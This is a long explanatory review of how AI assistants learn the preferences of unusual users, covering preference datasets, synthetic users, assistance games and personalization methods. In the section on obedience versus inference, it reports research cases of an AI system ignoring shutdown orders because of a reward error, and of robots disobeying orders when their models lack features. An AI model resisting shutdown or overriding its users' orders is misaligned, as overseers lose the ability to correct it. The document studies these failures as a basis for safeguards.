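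On politics, all three models scored 13.8 percent with the plain prompt. This would happen if each gave the same fixed answers for every respondent. QuirkyMind raised Llama's score to 48.4 percent. But its training data came from other people in the same surveys, so some of the improvement may come from learning which answers are common. The overall scores do not show how much of the improvement comes from following atypical people.

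### Simulating a person and serving one

A researcher who simulates a survey respondent wants the model to say what that person would say, whereas a user wants answers that suit them. If the liberal who supports higher military spending asks for help with a letter to a newspaper about that opinion, the assistant does not have to predict it. Harm occurs when the assistant uses a stereotype to fill in something the user has left unsaid, for example by recommending only articles that argue for cuts.

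In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), three models received the demographic details of 100 World Values Survey respondents and predicted their answers to 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. Their accuracy was only slightly above chance, at about 30 to 40 percent in most tests, and asking them to reason step by step made no significant difference. In one case, a man born in the 1970s agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl, but a model predicted that he would strongly disagree.

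Yu and colleagues also had the models write several opinions that people with each demographic feature might hold, then use these to choose an answer. The answers became more varied but no more reliably accurate. For half the questions, the models produced only one point of view whatever the demographic details. Yu and colleagues attribute this to training on human feedback, though they do not compare the models with versions trained without it.

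Low accuracy in this test is partly unavoidable, because even a perfect model could not deduce a person's opinions from age, sex and education. The single point of view is more worrying for an assistant, since it suggests that some outlooks hardly come up unless the user introduces them. Results also depend on the prompt. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models and found fewer stereotypes and more realistic survey answers when the prompt was written as an interview, or suggested a person's background through a name instead of a label. A poor simulation may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to limits on what the model can represent.

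Persona studies show which assumptions a model tends to make when it knows little about someone. The experiments on flights and on individuals' earlier answers are a better guide to how an assistant would learn about a user, because their evidence is what the person has chosen or said.

### Larger and newer models

These findings come from models smaller or older than the best assistants of late 2026. Spectrum Tuning and QuirkyMind used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Bayesian teaching used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The strongest untrained models in the flight task, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old. The study of persona collapse is from 2026, but its general-purpose models had at most 32 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues tested a larger model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, but left out models that specialize in reasoning.

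Larger models seem to learn better from a user's choices. In the flight task, the larger version of each model family improved more over five rounds than the smaller one. Llama 3, for example, gained 13 points with 70 billion parameters and 2 points with 8 billion. Larger models were not consistently better at simulating people. Lutz and colleagues got their best results from a model with 7 billion parameters and found a 70-billion one less effective. In the personality test by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen3 closely matched 80 percent of real respondents with 4 billion parameters and 64 percent with 32 billion.

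Reasoning might help a newer model work out an unusual user's preferences before it answers, since Gemma did better when the researchers used its ratings to calculate which flight to choose. There is little evidence either way. Step-by-step prompts did not help Gemma 2, but it had not been trained to reason at length. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters has a reasoning mode, and its simulated people came close to 64 percent of real respondents whether the mode was on or off, but that experiment tested role-play rather than learning from a user's choices. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would still help larger models or those trained to reason.

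## Who the training users are and how the population can be widened

A personalized model's expectations come from the people in its preference data and the answers they could choose between. These people may be paid raters, ordinary users of a product, or characters invented by another model. Researchers have documented the raters well in a few public datasets, but AI companies disclose very little about their own raters.

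### Who supplies the choices

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought a wider range of people than earlier datasets had included. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They asked each person to hold six conversations with language models, some on any subject and some on personal values or controversial topics. Two of the samples roughly matched the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity. All participants spoke English, and they were still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

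The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, covers fewer countries but more languages. Its 3,603 raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The table compares both datasets with HH, an older one from Anthropic.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
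| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Shows which rater made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |

HH cannot be used to train a personalized model because it does not link choices made by the same person. PRISM and Community Alignment can, but they are small samples for studying rare preferences. For example, the engineer who wants every answer to open with the strongest objection has a preference held by one user in 2,000. If raters were random draws from all users, PRISM would have a 53 percent chance of including at least one person with this preference, and Community Alignment an 84 percent chance. The expected number of such people would be below two in each dataset.

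The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained the model on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, but not on interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself. It also used data from vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from its earlier models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists preference data, chats that users submit through a feedback button or otherwise allow Anthropic to use, and data from employees who use internal models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic adds that workers from data-work platforms help with "preference selection". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose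 AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, mentions human-preference data and users' chats with Gemini Apps.

None of these disclosures gives the number of raters, their countries or how many choices each one made. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, found 80 such summaries and has graded 64 of them. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness and the one for Gemini 3 Pro a C, while some smaller developers earn an A+. But the EU's template has no question about raters, so even a top grade does not mean that a summary describes them.

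User feedback also overrepresents people who bother to give it. Suppose 10 percent of users prefer long answers, and frustration with short ones makes them press a feedback button five times as often as everyone else. They then supply 36 percent of the feedback, and a model trained on it would greatly overestimate how common their preference is. Privacy settings also affect whose chats are used for training. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that in September 2025 Anthropic began using chats for training unless users opt out, where previously they had to opt in. The change brings in people who never touch their settings, but the most privacy-conscious users remain underrepresented.

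### When every answer on offer is alike

Training data can include a user without revealing one of their preferences, if the replies they compare don't differ in that respect. Suppose Dina and Emil have each lost a parent and ask an assistant for support. Dina's reward for a reply is its warmth, plus 2 points if it appeals to faith. Emil's is its warmth, minus 2 points if it does. Both see the same two secular replies, one of them a point warmer than the other. Each favors the warmer reply by one point, so the comparison doesn't reveal that they differ on faith.

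If Dina and Emil always choose the reply with the higher reward, their choices are identical. If they choose less consistently, as in the Bradley-Terry model, each picks the warmer reply 73 percent of the time, and their records differ only by chance. Even a thousand such comparisons would not reduce a model's uncertainty about Dina's faith. But if the model compares a religious reply with a secular one of equal warmth, Dina picks the religious one 88 percent of the time and Emil 12 percent, so a single choice changes the odds that the user is Dina rather than Emil by a factor of 7.4.

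More raters like Dina would not help, and neither would feedback from users of a popular assistant, since they mostly react to whatever that assistant writes by default.

PRISM has this problem in a milder form. Up to four models answered each opening message, but after that the participant chose between two replies from the same model, which were more alike and received closer scores. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not distort the ratings. A participant who wanted a full page of detail about a sore knee therefore never saw one, but could still say so in writing, because Kirk and colleagues asked what was missing from each conversation.

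### How much people and models vary

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap by comparing people's preferences with models' default answers. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people across the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four replies to each. Two replies expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default reply.

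The main analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from religious and traditional values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. A choice scored 1 at the secular or self-expression end, 0.5 if balanced and 0 at the other end. A person's score on each dimension was the average across their choices. In every country, people's scores spread widely around the middle, with many in each of the four corners.

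Twenty-one language models answered the same requests, and GPT-4o judged which values their answers expressed. In English, nearly all the scores fell on the secular side of one dimension and the self-expression side of the other. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned the opposite way.

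Some of the spread among people is probably noise. A person's score is based on at most about 14 relevant choices, while a model's is based on 42 answers, so more of the randomness averages out. GPT-4o also made mistakes, agreeing with the researchers' labels 80 to 91 percent of the time. Neither problem explains why all 21 models fall in the same corner. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

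Making word choice more random did not reliably make the values in the replies more varied. When a model independently wrote four replies with high randomness, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30 percent of the time. At the 15 percent rate, a rater who starts six conversations has a 38 percent chance of never seeing a reply to an opening message that expresses traditional values.

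### Deliberately varied answers

As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write a set of four replies that "represent diverse values", without naming any. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60 percent, and the share with a survival reply to 53 percent. At 60 percent, the chance of seeing no traditional reply in six conversations falls from 38 percent to 0.4 percent.

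They then tested whether a model could learn more from such sets. They compared three sources of candidate answers to PRISM's opening messages: independent replies from one Llama model, the original replies from 21 models, and varied replies from the Llama model. GPT-4o stood in for the rater and always preferred the answer closer to a chosen value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on independent replies, whether from one model or 21, expressed that value more than the original model did only about half the time, no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on the varied replies did so roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time.

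GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results, so the exact figures may be too favorable. Comparing the three sources is still informative because the same model graded all of them. But this rater's choices depend on only one value, so the test shows that a model can learn such a value, not that it can tell individual people apart. The Community Alignment dataset offers three varied replies and one default reply to each opening message, but Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit on it from giving each person individual weights.

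A request for diverse values also produces only the kinds of diversity that the model associates with the word "values". It would help Dina, but it would probably not produce an answer that opens with an objection or one with twice as many citations.

### Over a million preferences from invented people

Researchers can avoid the cost of recruiting people by using synthetic users. To train and test FSPO, Singh and colleagues generated 1.378 million preference examples for three tasks. In the first, a model writes reviews in a user's style, and in the second it explains things at a user's level of education. In the third, which has about 420,000 examples, it answers general questions from 1,500 invented people.

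For the general questions, the researchers combined ages, genders and places and generated 30 characters for each combination. GPT-4o wrote questions that anyone might ask, and others that suited a trait, such as an older person's question about retirement. For each question, a model listed several points of view and wrote an answer from each one. If the question was how to learn to cook, for example, one answer might recommend videos and another a class. A model then chose between pairs of answers on behalf of each character. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and discarded pairs for which the order changed the choice.

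Without diverse answers, the characters would have had little to disagree about. Even at high randomness, ten answers from a small Llama model to the same question had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. Points of view lowered this to 0.78, and a mixture of several models lowered it to 0.71.

A model can't learn a character's preferences if the labels don't follow a consistent pattern. If a description leaves out someone's diet, the labeling model may choose a vegan cake for that person in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When a description did not settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a line to the description that would lead to the same choice in future. The researchers then relabeled the character's preferences using the improved description. The average uncertainty of a label fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is roughly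 the difference between giving the character's usual answer 66 percent of the time and giving it 97 percent of the time.

Singh and colleagues argue that diversity and consistency are both crucial because meta-learning needs many different tasks with a common structure. They measured how their techniques changed the data, but their experiments do not isolate how much each property contributes to performance with real people.

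### From invented users to real ones

Across the three tasks, GPT-4o judged the personalized answers better for the synthetic user than the original model's 87 percent of the time. On the general questions, the basic version of FSPO won 82.6 percent of comparisons, and a version that first writes a description of the user won 90.3 percent, almost as many as a model given the true description.

Much of this gain came from training on the preferences rather than from personalization. A model trained on the same preferences, but given no information about the individual, beat the original model 72.4 percent of the time on the general questions. Adapting to the user added only about ten points in the basic version.

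The human study had 50 participants from Prolific, split evenly by gender and continent. Each made nine choices, which the model used to learn about them, and then compared two answers to each of 11 new questions. Participants preferred the personalized answer to the original model's 68 percent of the time and to that of a model fine-tuned on the synthetic answers 72 percent of the time, an average of about 70 percent. The study did not include the unpersonalized model that had done so well with synthetic users, so it is unclear how much of that preference is due to personalization.

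The researchers matched competing answers for length, format and number of viewpoints, and they asked only harmless questions that one might ask a recommender, such as which podcast to try. They deliberately left out values and politics, so the study doesn't show whether the method would distinguish Dina from Emil. It also can't identify people whom the model served badly, because one person's win rate, based on 11 answers, has a standard error of about 14 points. If one of the 50 had rare tastes and rejected every personalized answer, the overall win rate would fall by only 1.4 points.

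Singh and colleagues also applied FSPO to PRISM, where it predicted 82.8 percent of choices, compared with 61.7 percent for a method without personalization. Other personalized models reached at most 68 percent on versions of PRISM, and the short description of this test does not explain why FSPO scored higher. The choices in PRISM came from real people, so the result is not evidence about synthetic users.

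### Whether invented users can exceed their inventor's prior

Users generated by a language model reflect that model's prior about what people are like, so training on them may just copy the prior into another model. Singh and colleagues reply that their random choices prevent this. When a character's description doesn't indicate a preference, GPT-4o picks at random, so the character can end up with any pattern of preferences, including ones GPT-4o would not otherwise have generated.

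The reply is right about combinations. If coin tosses decide ten of a character's tastes, all 1,024 combinations are equally likely, including any that the model might rate as odd. But a coin toss can only select among answers that a model has written. If none of those answers opens with the strongest objection, no character will prefer one that does, whether there are 1,500 characters or 1.5 million.

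Other steps tend to make the characters more typical. When a description does determine a choice, the labeling model predicts what, say, a 56-year-old Swiss financial analyst would like, and it may well rely on a stereotype. The researchers also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because some overlap helps a model transfer what it learns from one user to another. Regenerating the data could remove the users who are hardest to learn about.

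The published example characters are also rather alike. The Swiss analyst and an artist from Asia both enjoy films about social issues and watch their spending, and the analyst shares an interest in sustainability with a young activist from Africa. Three examples are weak evidence, but Xiao and colleagues measured more than a thousand simulated people and found similar clustering.

Synthetic users clearly help developers set the share of each preference in the training population. A developer who knows that some people want the objection first can create 100 synthetic users with that preference in an afternoon. If one person in 2,000 has it, a random sample would need about 200,000 people to include as many. The developer can also easily generate the larger training population that heavy-tailed distributions require. Both uses are limited to preferences that someone has already thought of.

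### When the model never writes the wanted answer

Even a perfect estimate of a user's tastes is useful only if the assistant can produce an answer that suits them. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives every user the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions. GPT-4o identifies features on which the possible answers differ, such as humor, and a small model scores each answer on 20 of them. The user's choices determine a personal weight for each feature, which produces a reward model for that user. The assistant writes several answers to a question, the reward model ranks them, and training moves the assistant toward the highest-ranked ones.

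Thonet and colleagues caution that this may fail when the base model does not produce the kind of answer the user wants, and that sampling with more randomness may not fix it. Suppose an assistant writes a religious reply once in 1,000 attempts, and the developer samples 16 replies to each question. More than 98 percent of these sets contain no religious reply, so even a reward model that scores replies exactly as Dina would cannot select one. Every method that trains on a model's own sampled answers has this limitation. As a possible remedy, Thonet and colleagues suggest having the model write all the candidates together as a varied list, much as the Community Alignment researchers did.

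A user's answers can be informative even when none of the options fits well, as long as the chosen ones fit slightly better than the rest. One of the simulated users in *FaST* is Grog, a half-orc barbarian from a fantasy game who prefers blunt, aggressive action. GPT-4o wrote the available actions and marked the one Grog would choose in each situation. A language model judge rated how well these choices suited him at 2.87 out of 5, compared with an average of 3.46 across ten characters. The personalized model's own actions for Grog scored 3.30, and the judge preferred them to the marked ones 71 percent of the time. The model had apparently learned from Grog's choices among mostly cautious options that he liked boldness, and could then generate bolder actions than any he had been offered.

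The same could work for Dina and Emil. If one reply appealed to faith a fifth as much as a fully religious reply does, Dina would pick it over an equally warm secular reply 60 percent of the time and Emil would pick it 40 percent of the time. About 19 such comparisons would provide as much evidence as one between a fully religious reply and a secular one.

### What each kind of widening can add

The simplest way to help Dina is to include a religious reply among the candidates. In the experiment with PRISM's opening messages, changing only the answers was enough for models to learn a value well that they could barely learn before. Whenever raters already hold a preference but have had no chance to express it, varying the answers should be the first step.

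Recruiting more raters helps when the answers vary but too few raters care about the difference, though it quickly becomes expensive for rare preferences. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or £10.50 each. At that rate, a developer who wanted ten people with a preference held by one in 2,000 would have to recruit about 20,000 participants and pay them £210,000. Recruiting in a place, language or profession where the preference is common would cost much less, if the developer knows of one.

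Synthetic users are best suited to unusual combinations of known tastes. A developer can invent combinations that no rater had, whereas giving more weight to hard users in training only increases the influence of people already in the data. But synthetic users cannot show how common a combination is, or whether real people who have it would choose as the model predicts.

Real people can also reveal preferences that no developer has listed, especially when they can explain their choices. Community Alignment raters wrote a reason for 44 percent of their comparisons. If one engineer writes that every answer should have started with the strongest objection, a developer can add answers that do so to the candidates, see how many other raters choose them, and create synthetic users who want them.

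## How an assistant should act for a user it cannot represent

Misreading a user does little harm until the assistant acts on it. The assistant may then write what someone else would want, dismiss the user's complaints as mistakes, and stop asking what the user prefers. Researchers study this problem with assistance games, in which a person and a machine pursue the same reward but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from what the person says and does.

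### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

Most of this research assumes that the person's reward is in the machine's set of candidate rewards, which is false for a user the machine cannot represent. Recent theoretical work such as *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still starts from a given set of possible preferences or goals.

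By Berk's theorem, enough evidence then makes the assistant nearly certain that it is helping the closest user it can represent, just as the two-type model became nearly certain after 100 choices that Ben belonged to the 80 percent type. This certainty removes the assistant's reason to ask questions. A question is useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does, so its value is at most the probability that the current reading is wrong times the benefit of correcting it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an assistant that uses this kind of calculation to decide when to ask. By the two-type model's figures, the value of asking Ben a question would be less than a hundred-billionth of that benefit, so the assistant would not ask even if answering took him only a second.

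The assistant also discounts corrections. Models of choice allow for mistakes, so if Ben picks a shorter answer, the model can treat it as one of the 20 percent of cases in which the 80 percent type does the same. He would have to pick the shorter answer about 18 times in a row to bring the model back to even odds between the 80 percent type and the 20 percent type, which is still its only alternative.

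Finally, the assistant optimizes the reward it has inferred, with nothing to protect the features that reward omits. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimizing for only some of the relevant features can, under certain assumptions, produce arbitrarily bad results. Suppose an assistant has learned that Carla likes brevity but cannot measure citations. Even if she loses two points for every point of brevity she gains when a citation is cut, the assistant will keep cutting until none are left.

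### When obedience beats inference

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers a person's reward from the orders and maximizes that reward. If the second robot has a correct model of the person, it never does worse on average, and it does better when the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve them well.

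The result changed when the robot had the wrong features. In simulations with ten features and ten possible actions, a robot that was missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it needed to be but still gained as much as possible in the long run. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

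An assistant that lacks the right features will never follow certain orders. Suppose its only feature is length, and a short, a medium and a long answer score −1, 0 and 1. A positive weight on length makes the long answer best, and a negative weight makes the short one best. No weight makes the medium answer better than both of the others, so a user who asks for it won't get it, however often they repeat the request.

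Uncertainty about what people want gives a system a reason to obey an instruction to stop, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this safeguard can fail if the reward function contains an error. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original form of the assistance game.) In Carey's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 points in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. One system in ten has a sign error that makes it calculate a gain of 54 points where there is a loss of 50. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person orders and ignores an order to shut down.

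The reward model that inferred that Carla disliked brevity, when she liked it, made the same kind of error, and more evidence from her did not correct it.

Carey proposes hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order. With suitable orders, the person gains 0.9 points on average, whereas every strategy loses points without the hard-coding. The remedy fails if the system can avoid the situations in which the order takes effect, so Carey argues for a small module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong, and for a system with no incentive to get around it. A chat assistant could apply the same idea by treating "stop" or "forget what you have learned about me" as a command rather than as more evidence about the user's tastes.

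Obedience has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that always obeyed would let a child switch it to manual driving. They expect robots eventually to decide for themselves when to follow orders, but want them to err toward obedience while their models of people are unreliable.

### Noticing that no represented user fits

An assistant could reserve its deference for users it can't represent, if it could recognize them. Since the posterior only compares represented users with one another, the assistant also needs a broad alternative, such as a learner that starts with every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely and then relies only on Ben's own choices. After Ben has picked the longer answer k times out of n, this learner puts the probability of another longer choice at

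(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 60 longer choices out of 100, the prediction is 59.8 percent.

At 0.105 nats per choice, the 80 percent type's extra loss on Ben averages 4.2 nats over 40 choices. The broad learner loses about 1.2 nats over the same period, mostly at the start. The difference of 3 nats corresponds to odds of 20 to 1 that the 80 percent type is the wrong description of Ben. After ten choices, the difference is only 0.5 nats, or odds of less than 2 to 1, so an assistant could not reliably tell in a first conversation that the description is wrong.

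Noisy feedback can produce the same record. For the 80 percent type, the longer answer's reward is 1.39 points higher. If the model also allows people to differ in consistency, a member of this type with a consistency factor β of 0.29 picks the longer answer 60 percent of the time, as Ben does. Ben may be careless, or he may follow a firm rule that the model lacks, such as wanting long answers only for things he has to explain to his children.

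Repeating a question can help show whether Ben chooses at random or follows a firm rule. If he picks at random, choosing one option 60 percent of the time, he will contradict his earlier choice 48 percent of the time when he sees the same pair again, whereas with a firm rule he never will. A random chooser has a 4 percent chance of making the same choice on all five of five repeated pairs, although a real person might be consistent because they remember their earlier choices.

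Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use β as the warning sign in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates β together with the person's reward. If every reward it can represent fits only with a low β, the robot concludes that none of them captures what the person wants. It can then stop and ask, or discard the person's correction.

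*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, describes a woman pushing a robot arm to keep it farther from her body. If the robot's model includes distance to the table but not distance to people, an ordinary learner interprets the push as a preference about distance to the table. In the 2020 user study, 12 people corrected an arm that was carrying a cup. When the robot's model lacked the feature they were correcting, such as the angle of the cup, the version that estimated β came significantly closer to the desired behavior than one that learned from every push. When the model contained the feature, the two versions performed about equally well.

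Participants also reported less unwanted learning, but they did not feel that the robot understood them significantly better. Estimating β keeps the robot from drawing a wrong conclusion, but it does not give the robot the missing feature. A chat assistant that always discarded corrections it could not explain would behave consistently but be useless to an unrepresented user, so it is better for the assistant to ask what the user meant.

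The warning can also fail to appear. Bobu and colleagues asked people to move a cup while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the person, but it did have one for distance from a laptop. From one starting position, some of the movements also kept the cup away from the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop. This problem is more common with rich models, because some hypothesis can nearly always explain a few examples. Bobu and colleagues say that only additional, more varied evidence can expose the error. They also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing preference from a wrong model of how people choose.

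Milli and colleagues propose a different test. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether the reward it would infer from each order alone would lead it to follow that order. If this check often fails, features are probably missing, and the robot continues to obey. In their simulations, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. But the test requires choices among several options. With only two answers that differ in some measured feature, some set of weights always favors the chosen one, so the check would never fail.

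Carey adds an objection that applies to any test of fit. If a system can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same label, it will predict the person's orders perfectly and then carry out the bad one. Similarly, an assistant that labels both religious and secular condolences "warm reply" could correctly predict every time that Dina will choose the warm reply, yet keep sending her secular ones.

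### Learning from one person instead of a population

An assistant could use the broad learner's predictions as well as its alarm. The table compares the broad learner's total extra loss, in nats, with that of the two-type model, whose prior comes from the population. The typical user, like 90 percent of the training users, picks the longer answer 20 percent of the time.

| Choices | Ben, population prior | Ben, individual learner | Typical user, population prior | Typical user, individual learner |
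|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 107 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

After a small initial loss from starting with the wrong type, the population model loses another 0.105 nats on each choice Ben makes. The individual learner's total loss grows only as half the natural logarithm of the number of choices, so a tenfold increase in choices adds about 1.15 nats. For the typical user, the population model does better than the individual learner. Its total loss over any number of choices is at most log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, the same amount it loses on each of Ben's choices.

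An assistant can combine the individual learner and the population model by giving them prior probabilities of 1 and 99 percent. A typical user's total loss then rises by at most 0.01 nats. Ben's total loss is at most log(100), or 4.6 nats, above the individual learner's, so after 100 choices it is at most 6.2 nats instead of 12.6. Accepting a small loss for typical users to limit a larger one for users like Ben follows the same logic as giving a robot more features than it seems to need.

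The example favors the individual learner, though, because that learner has only one number to learn. The total loss from learning grows in proportion to the number of weights, and with 20 weights it is roughly ten times the logarithm of the number of choices. Learning from scratch would then take about 600 choices before its total loss fell below that of a steady 0.105 nats per choice.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, built an individual learner for language models using dueling bandits, a family of methods that learn by offering two options and observing which one a person picks. For every question, the language model writes two answers word by word. One follows the current estimate of the user's reward as closely as possible. The other gets a bonus for wording whose effect on the reward is still uncertain. The user picks one, and a small network learns to estimate the reward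 from all the choices so far. The language model's weights don't change.

In a test with Llama 3.1 and a simulated user who wanted concise answers, a separate reward model gave the unguided model a score of 0.39. *T-POP* scored 0.56 after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end. In broader tests, scores leveled off after 40 to 60 choices. Deliberate exploration helped, as the full method had reached 0.64 after 20 choices, while a version that sampled its second answer at random had reached 0.51. An assistant that always gives its best guess would therefore probably learn more slowly.

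Qu and colleagues also reversed some of the simulated user's choices. With 30 percent reversed, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649, which they present as evidence of robustness. But with about half reversed, the score was still 0.610, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward network. Choices reversed at random half the time carry no information about what the user wants, so unless that run was lucky, much of the improvement must have come from something other than the user's preferences.

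It is also unclear how much *T-POP* would help someone unusual. GPT-4o simulated all the users, and the main tests covered four common preferences: creative, verbose, concise and uplifting answers. *T-POP* doesn't use a prior learned from other users' choices, but it still depends on the language model's own prior, because at each step it considers only the 40 words or word fragments that the model rates most likely to continue each answer. If the model almost never begins a reply with a prayer, Dina will rarely have the chance to choose one. *T-POP* is also slow, taking 23 seconds per question, about twice as long as the fastest comparable method it was timed against.

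### Asking questions and following instructions

An assistant can use a well-chosen question to ask directly about a preference that the answers on offer do not reveal. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot is given a list of the features that its evidence has left unclear. It aims its questions at those features and explains to the person what to look for. It learned the true reward faster than standard methods, both in simulation and with real people. But any mistake in the list carries over into what the robot learns, and it could ask Carla about citations only if they were already on the list.

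An open question, such as "What would have made this answer better?", has no such restriction, since users can name a feature that no developer thought of. But every question takes the user's time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) accounts for this in training by simulating a user who may run out of patience. It removes details from a full image description and rewards the assistant for recovering the value those details had to the simulated user.

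Users can also state a preference without being asked. The assistant then doesn't have to infer a rare rule from their choices, which is where a lack of in-context steerability does the most harm. In the *T-POP* experiment, prompting Llama 3.1 for the desired trait raised its score only from 0.39 to 0.44. Three other language models, also used as judges, preferred the prompted model's answers to the unguided model's 84 percent of the time on average, compared with 95.5 percent for *T-POP*. The Llama model had only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably follow the instruction better.

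However, people can't always describe what they like, and those whom the defaults suit least have the most to explain. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that minority communities may have to do more of this unpaid explaining than others. An assistant can reduce the work by remembering what a user has said and letting the user inspect and correct the record. Inferring everything silently would save users more effort, but they would no longer be personalizing the assistant deliberately.

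### Whether some values should stay out of reach

Developers sometimes choose not to serve a preference. Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of limits, in which a lower level can't override a higher one. The law comes first and forbids, for example, personalizing a model to produce incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own limits, so one may allow models with far-left or far-right values while another permits only centrist positions. Users decide everything else, such as reading level and style.

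The main argument for limits is that adapted models could harm other people. A user could adapt a model to write misogynistic comments at scale, and millions of assistants that each confirm their owner's opinions could deepen political divisions. Kirk and colleagues also caution that a model fitted to someone's choices may not serve what that person would, on reflection, consider their interests.

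The case against deliberate limits concerns who sets them. Kirk and colleagues describe earlier practice as a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which feedback typically came from fewer than 100 people following guidelines written by a few developers. A company may also set limits to protect its profits. And models fail to serve many preferences that nobody decided to exclude. Nobody decided that Dina should not receive a religious reply, so an argument for deliberate limits cannot justify that gap.

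Developers can also limit what an assistant will do without limiting which users it can represent. If the assistant recognizes a preference and declines to act on it, the user can see the refusal, object to it or go elsewhere. If the preference lies outside the support of the pretraining distribution, the assistant treats the user as someone else without any sign that it is doing so. The risk that a model with a detailed picture of an extremist's tastes would be easier to misuse may justify keeping the worst content out of personalization altogether, but it is a weak reason to leave ordinary religious, political or stylistic preferences out of the training data. The protection would also be limited, because pretraining text contains extremist views anyway.

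OpenAI's current policy has a similar hierarchy. In October 2026, the company revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A new section of the Model Spec explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what a person wants.

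The document also asks models to remain correctable and not to evade oversight or shutdown, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. Carey wanted to secure the same behavior, but here it depends on training instead of a separate verified module. OpenAI concedes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A user who fits none of the familiar patterns is likely to be a difficult case.

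The revision also removes most of the detailed guidance on style, so that style can depend more on each user's preferences. This makes it easier for unusual users to get the style they ask for. But the model has to infer more, so a wrong inference does more harm to users who don't state their preferences.
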